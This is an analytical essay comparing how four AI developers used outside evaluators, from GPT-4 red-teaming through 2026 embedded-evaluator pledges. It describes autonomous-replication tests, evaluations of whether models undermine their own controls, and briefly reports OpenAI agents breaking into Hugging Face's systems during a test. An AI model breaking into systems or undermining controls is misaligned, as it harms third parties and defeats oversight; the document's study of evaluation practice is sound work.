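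The table shows what one would expect from each developer if a single explanation were the whole story.

| Explanation | OpenAI | Anthropic | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house capacity | Outsiders fill gaps in a small staff | Same as OpenAI | Employees do the testing | Employees do the testing |
| Personal ties and beliefs about risk | Early tests for extreme dangers, by people it knows | Same as OpenAI | Tests for harmful content | Tests for harmful content |
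| Release route | More testing for GPT-2 than for hosted models | Less testing, since it hosts its models | Most testing for Llama 2 | Less testing, since it hosts its models |
| Competition | Short tests in a close race | Short tests in a close race | Short tests in a close race | Short tests after ChatGPT, longer ones before |
| Secrecy and reputation | Outsiders lend a young company credibility | Same as OpenAI | Outsiders could embarrass an established company | Same as Meta |
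| Government requests | Outside testing from July 2023 | Outside testing from July 2023 | Outside testing from July 2023 | Outside testing from July 2023 |
| Reporting | Similar testing, fuller account | Similar testing, partial account | Similar testing, partial account | Similar testing, thin account |

### In-house capacity

Practices may have diverged because a company with thousands of engineers, lawyers and security staff can test a model itself, while a start-up may need outside help. Google fits this explanation well, since it already had people reviewing projects under its AI Principles and could ask tens of thousands of employees to try Bard.

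Meta was far larger than OpenAI but still paid outsiders to attack Llama 2, and Google used a vendor's crowdworkers to judge LaMDA's answers. Both companies used outside labour despite their size, though being large may have made them less inclined to ask outsiders what to test.

Beth Barnes, who led ARC Evals, compared the companies' strengths in a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024). She said Google could meet some security requirements fairly easily because it already had teams and isolated machines for protecting Gmail data, and that larger companies had more people monitoring content. OpenAI and Anthropic would find security and monitoring harder, but might be better placed to do detailed research on what a model can do. Barnes was talking about safety policies in general, but if she is right, the smaller companies invited ARC Evals to help with something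 they were already relatively good at, which a shortage of staff would not explain.

Outside testers also take up staff time, which small companies have less of. A comment on the AI Lab Watch post about external evaluators describes some practical problems between Anthropic and METR (formerly ARC Evals). Anthropic was rebuilding the system that ran its models while METR needed a model that stayed online, and both organisations grew so quickly that their points of contact kept changing.

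Capacity may matter more when it means knowledge of a particular subject. Barnes said that METR did little testing for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers because other people knew those fields better. Most software companies, even large ones, probably employ few people who can check a recipe for a nerve agent. Google's decision to add weapons to its tests in 2023 may therefore have created its need for outside groups, even though it had more employees than the other three developers needed for their own tests.

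Google also made poor use of some of its capacity. According to the Bloomberg article reprinted in Insurance Journal, the company promised in 2021 to double its AI ethics team. Current and former workers said that by early 2023 Google had told its safety staff not to obstruct or try to stop new generative AI tools.

### Personal ties and beliefs about risk

The people behind ARC Evals knew OpenAI and Anthropic well. Barnes left OpenAI in summer 2022 to work at ARC. An old ARC Evals homepage lists two advisers, Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky. Christiano was ARC's chief executive and had been a researcher at OpenAI. Karnofsky ran Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, when it recommended a $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017. He joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement, according to Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI General Support* (2017).

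Christiano and Dario Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI then, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Amodei later became chief executive of Anthropic, and Karnofsky married Amodei's sister Daniela, Anthropic's president. Karnofsky has disclosed a financial interest in both OpenAI and Anthropic through her.

These ties may have made OpenAI and Anthropic more willing to trust ARC Evals with an unreleased model. ARC Evals' homepage lists the two companies as its only partners, though it was looking for others.

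Shared beliefs may have mattered as much as trust, because ARC Evals tested for a danger that most chatbot reviewers did not look for. Tests against a content policy, such as Google's for LaMDA or Meta's for Llama 2, measure how often a model's answers break the developer's rules. Employees can run these tests well because they know the policy, and so can crowdworkers with clear instructions.

To test for autonomous replication, ARC Evals gave a model a task, such as installing an open-source language model on a server, and simulated the result of any action that could do harm. If the model wrote an email to a stranger, for instance, a researcher received it and replied in the stranger's place. The result depended on whether the model completed the task, even if everything it wrote was polite, so the test had no list of forbidden answers. A company that worried mainly about insults and bad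 medical advice would have had little reason to order such a test.

Barnes gave AXRP a reason for starting with this danger. Evaluators may try many ways of getting a model to help with a biological weapon and fail. But their failure is no longer reassuring if the model can obtain billions of dollars and run many copies of itself, because it can then try far more approaches than they did.

ARC Evals also believed that a developer should not decide alone whether to release an AI system that carried a significant risk of global catastrophe. Anthropic had a similar concern about its own decisions. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes an independent body of five trustees that the company set up because it expected some of its decisions to have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

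Another sign of shared thinking is the idea that a developer should commit in advance to stop scaling up its models under certain conditions. Barnes said the idea came mostly from Christiano, herself and a colleague, who had been discussing what developers should promise since about late 2022. Anthropic, which had partly developed the idea independently, was the first to publish such a policy, followed by OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

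Google had ties to these people through DeepMind. Barnes had worked there, and DeepMind researchers wrote the May 2023 paper on extreme risks with colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic and ARC. But another part of the company built LaMDA and PaLM. In April 2023, Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, and the combined laboratory built Gemini. The merger may have given researchers who worried about extreme risks more influence over Google's main products, though this is an inference from the order of events.

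Personal ties explain much less about the other outside testers. OpenAI's partners for GPT-2 were mostly universities, and the 50 or so experts who tested GPT-4 came from many fields. Barnes said OpenAI had approached ARC as part of its general red-teaming programme. OpenAI would therefore probably have had outside testers for GPT-4 even if it had never heard of ARC.

The ties also made ARC Evals less independent. Barnes probably still owned OpenAI equity while her team tested GPT-4. She sold all of it in 2023, and had made a legally binding pledge to donate 80 per cent. When she left OpenAI, she had also signed a secret agreement not to disparage it. Barnes said she had understood that the agreement allowed true and reasonable criticism, and that separate confidentiality rules already covered most of what she knew from private sources.

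### The release route

Nobody can take back model weights once they are published, so a company that plans to publish them has more reason to test first. Meta's behaviour fits this fairly well from Llama 2 onwards. It had relied mainly on benchmarks for LLaMA, which it meant to give only to approved researchers, but it assembled 350 people to attack Llama 2, which almost anyone could download. It also held back the 34-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 for more red teaming. OpenAI let research groups study GPT-2 for months before publishing the largest version.

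But Meta published Galactica's weights in November 2022 without comparable testing. OpenAI and Anthropic also gave outsiders a larger role in testing their hosted models than Meta did in testing Llama 2. The release route can explain why a developer tests more, but not why it uses outsiders, since employees could do all the extra testing.

How a company releases its models may also affect outside testing. A company that runs an API can give a specialist early access with little more than an account. OpenAI had run one since 2020, while Google did not open PaLM 2 to developers until 2023 and would have had to make special arrangements for earlier models. Meta could expect researchers to examine Llama 2 once they had downloaded it, which may have made independent testing before release seem less necessary. There is no direct evidence that either consideration influenced the companies' decisions.

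### Competition

Outside testing takes time and exposes an unreleased product to outsiders, which gives companies racing their competitors two reasons to skip it. Google was in a hurry after ChatGPT's release. According to Insurance Journal, it wanted to add generative AI to its most important products within months, ideally before OpenAI and Microsoft could use the technology to challenge its search business. Samsung was reportedly considering replacing Google with Microsoft's Bing as the search engine on its devices. Meta was also short of time, according to its own explanation for delaying a Llama 2 model.

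OpenAI had the same rivals, yet spent about seven months testing and adjusting GPT-4. Being ahead may have made this easier, because a month's delay would have done less harm to OpenAI than to Google. But Anthropic worked with ARC Evals even though it was behind OpenAI. Little outside testing is documented for OpenAI's earlier release of ChatGPT, which put the company ahead with the public.

Competition also can't explain Google's earlier practices. There is no good evidence that outside specialists red-teamed LaMDA in 2021 or PaLM in early 2022, when the company was under much less competitive pressure. Neither model was open to the public, so Google had less need of outside testers then, but it could have used that time to build relationships with them before it needed them for Bard. Competition therefore better explains why Google launched Bard over its reviewers' objections than why nearly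 all of those reviewers were employees.

Some people at Google thought the public should get new technology as soon as possible because feedback would improve it faster. Gaurav Nemade, a product manager who worked on Google's chatbots until 2020, told Bloomberg that he saw some positive changes from the "code red" and the pressure from OpenAI. If managers also believed that public feedback would improve the technology faster, they may have considered early users a substitute for specialist testers.

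Competition can also encourage outside testing. After OpenAI published a system card describing the work of more than 50 experts, a rival with an equally powerful model would have looked careless if it could not cite any outside testing. This may have influenced Google when it prepared Gemini, though the company has not said so.

### Secrecy and reputation

An outside tester might leak a product plan or tell a newspaper about a model's embarrassing answer, but can also make the company's safety claims more believable. An established company with a valuable brand has more to lose from the embarrassment than a young company does, and less to gain from the credibility.

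Google had reason to fear embarrassment. In 2015 its Photos service labelled pictures of a Black software developer and his friend as "gorillas". Three years later the company had still not fixed the underlying technology and had instead removed all results for that word and a few related ones. Google was also secretive towards its own staff. Before the "code red", one former employee told Bloomberg, engineers could find it hard to access Google's most advanced models and often tried out ideas on other companies' models first. Later, the teams building AI features worked so separately that other employees could not see the full scope of the work. A company that restricts its own engineers like this is unlikely to give outsiders much access.

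When Google withheld its image generator Imagen in 2022, it saw value in outside auditing but was wary of unrestricted access. This wariness is the closest Google came to stating a motive, and it concerns misuse of the model at least as much as leaks. A company can guard against leaks with a contract, as OpenAI did with its GPT-2 partners. ARC Evals tested both GPT-4 and Claude under non-disclosure agreements, and Barnes said her organisation could publish related research only if the companies agreed afterwards. Fear of leaks therefore explains why a company would restrict outside testers better than it explains why a company would have no outside testers.

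OpenAI has acknowledged that external testing benefits its reputation. Its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives several reasons for outside assessments, including checking its safety claims, finding blind spots and fostering trust in its evaluations and safeguards. This is OpenAI's own account of its motives, but the company wrote it for the public more than two years after GPT-4, so it may not match its reasons in 2022.

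External testing can lend more credibility than the testers' work justifies. In *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role*, METR asked people not to think of its informal pilots with GPT-4 and Claude as audits, and said nobody had formally expected the results to affect release decisions. Barnes told AXRP that she felt bad if her organisation had given people the impression that independent oversight already existed. She compared its role to measuring the air quality in a chicken barn rather than writing angry letters about the farm.

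### Government requests

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by seven companies. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, including all four developers compared here. If government requests were the main cause of external testing, the four should have started testing with outsiders around then, and their practices should have become more alike.

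The text of the commitments, White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), begins with a promise of "internal and external red-teaming". For every major public release within their scope, the companies agreed to develop a detailed red-teaming regime that included "drawing on independent domain experts". They also agreed to give significant attention to five subjects:

- biological, chemical and radiological risks
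- cyber capabilities
- the effects of connecting a model to tools, including control of physical systems
- a model's capacity to copy itself
- risks to society, such as bias and discrimination

The wording of the commitments left the companies a lot of freedom. A developer could meet them by inviting a few independent experts, such as chemists, to work to its own instructions. It did not have to give them a minimum amount of time, any particular access to the model or the right to publish. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements with Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft* notes that the commitments called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

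The commitments were also narrow in scope. Where they mentioned particular models, they covered only those more powerful overall than GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and any other model already released. The September version, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), instead compares a new model with the company's own most advanced one, which is a much lower bar for a company whose models are behind the leaders.

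The White House commitments can't have caused the testing of GPT-4 or Llama 2, because both models were released before the commitments were announced on 21 July 2023. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March, and Meta released Llama 2 on 18 July. The companies may have anticipated the commitments, since the White House had announced other AI initiatives in May and two US senators had written to Meta about the LLaMA leak in June. But OpenAI had been recruiting experts to test GPT-4 since August 2022. WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023) notes that many AI companies were already red-teaming their models when they signed.

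The commitments are most likely to have made a difference in Google's testing of Gemini. When the Gemini report lists the areas Google tested, it cites the commitments, President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI and the Bletchley Declaration, which governments agreed at the AI safety summit in Britain that November. The subjects that outside groups tested also closely match the White House list, except that they don't include tools and physical systems as a separate subject.

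The scope could explain why Google documented outside testing of Ultra in more detail than testing of Pro. Google presented Ultra as its most capable model but compared Pro with GPT-3.5 in its announcement for Bard users, so Pro would probably not have counted as more powerful than everything already released. This is an inference, and Google may have concentrated on Ultra because it was potentially more dangerous.

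Meta's Code Llama also fits this reading. Meta released it in August 2023, a month after signing the commitments, and only its employees red-teamed it. The commitments did not require anything else, because Code Llama was not more powerful overall than GPT-4.

The companies also promised to publish reports on new models within scope, including their safety evaluations and the results of adversarial testing. They could withhold details of dangerous capabilities if disclosing them would be irresponsible. Google's report on Ultra described how the outside groups worked but left out their findings. The exception for dangerous capabilities could cover findings about weapons, but it seems unlikely to cover findings about political neutrality.

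As Barnes understood the executive order, developers had to give the government the results of the evaluations they ran, but it was unclear whether the government could make them run any. A company could therefore comply with a half-hearted test.

### Differences in reporting

Some of the differences may be in what the developers published rather than in how they tested. If all four had used similar outside testers, but OpenAI had written about them at length and Google had not, the public record would look much as it does now.

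Barnes's interview with AXRP gives some support to this idea. She said she could not necessarily talk about everything her organisation had done with AI companies. Some had given it computing credits, let it fine-tune a model, let it work with one of their researchers, or let it try an early model without formally evaluating it. Any of the four developers could have had such an arrangement without anybody mentioning it.

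The choice of documents greatly affects how much external testing Anthropic appears to have had. Someone who read only its launch post for Claude would conclude that no independent evaluator had been involved, because much of the evidence of its partnership with ARC Evals comes from ARC Evals.

For Google, though, differences in reporting probably do not explain the whole gap. The company published a detailed account of LaMDA's testing, down to the number of volunteers, and mentioning outside specialists would have made it more credible. Bloomberg spoke to eighteen current and former workers about Bard, and its article mentions no outside evaluation. ARC Evals did not list Google as a partner either. Google could have arranged an outside test in secret, but that would have meant hiding something that reflected well on it.

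It is unclear how much outsiders contributed to Meta's testing. If they did most of the testing of Llama 2, Meta's practice was closer to OpenAI's than the Llama 2 paper suggests.

### Too few companies to separate the causes

Four companies are too few to separate seven possible causes statistically. OpenAI and Anthropic were both young and relatively small, had links to ARC and worried about extreme risks. Any of these features could explain why they invited an independent evaluator, and the comparison includes no small company without links to ARC. The two companies are also not fully separate cases, because former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic and may have brought OpenAI's habits with them.

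Changes within one company are more informative than differences between companies, since many of the company's features stay the same. Google was about as large when it tested Gemini as when it launched Bard, it still hosted its models, and competition had not eased, so these factors can't easily explain why it began to use independent groups. But between March and December 2023, Google merged its laboratories and signed the White House commitments, and OpenAI published the GPT-4 system card. All three events could have encouraged the change, and the dates alone can't show which mattered most.

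### The pledges of 2026

New promises the companies made in September 2026 give another indication of whether shared commitments make developers more alike. During a test that July, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 12 September, Dario Amodei pledged that Anthropic would take in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same.

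Later that month all four developers signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, together with Nvidia and xAI. The voluntary accord encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to a CNBC report reposted by Formosa Deportiva as *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, but does not specify who pays the evaluators, what they can see or whom they report to.

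Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* warned on 30 September 2026 that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or resources, or if their findings had little influence on the companies' decisions. Apollo became one of the first organisations to test this. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, dated 16 November, announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire.

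The four have quite different terms:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Published terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors | Six people for four months |
| METR | Alignment and monitoring, with a focus on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two assessments, narrower than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | OpenAI's own tests of alignment after training | Six weeks on site |
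| Goodfire | Models during training, to find and correct faults | Works mainly for OpenAI's researchers but will publish findings |

The details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026).

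OpenAI says that, depending on the assessment, outsiders can see model checkpoints, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and talk to the researchers responsible. This is far more than the black-box access ARC Evals had to GPT-4. But OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for security reasons or to protect intellectual property, and it chooses which employees Apollo may interview. Apollo did secure the right to publicly disclose the limits it worked under, so readers of its reports should at least be able to tell what it could not examine.

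Critics argue that this falls short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also quotes OpenAI's reply that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

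Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible and welcomes the programme, but agrees that it does not meet the promise of employee-level access. He points out that OpenAI linked it to the White House accord and did not mention Altman's stronger pledge. This suggests a weakness of shared commitments, which is that a company can measure itself against a vague promise made with its competitors even when it has made a more demanding one of its own.

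Secrecy has remained a source of conflict. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed.

Anthropic chose a different kind of evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic's first will be the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business Faculty will lead the work. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, and the two have run a joint business group since December 2025. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should not have other significant business with the companies they assess. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with non-profits that would use their own money but still depend on the company for access.

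The four developers have come closest to common terms in their work with METR on its first Frontier Risk Report, in 2026. All four let METR test internal models, read the models' written reasoning and review unpublished evidence about the risk of AI agents intentionally causing harm inside the companies. METR wrote a private report for each company, and each company could then decide which of its unpublished evidence METR could make public. In 2023, ARC Evals had listed only OpenAI and Anthropic as partners.
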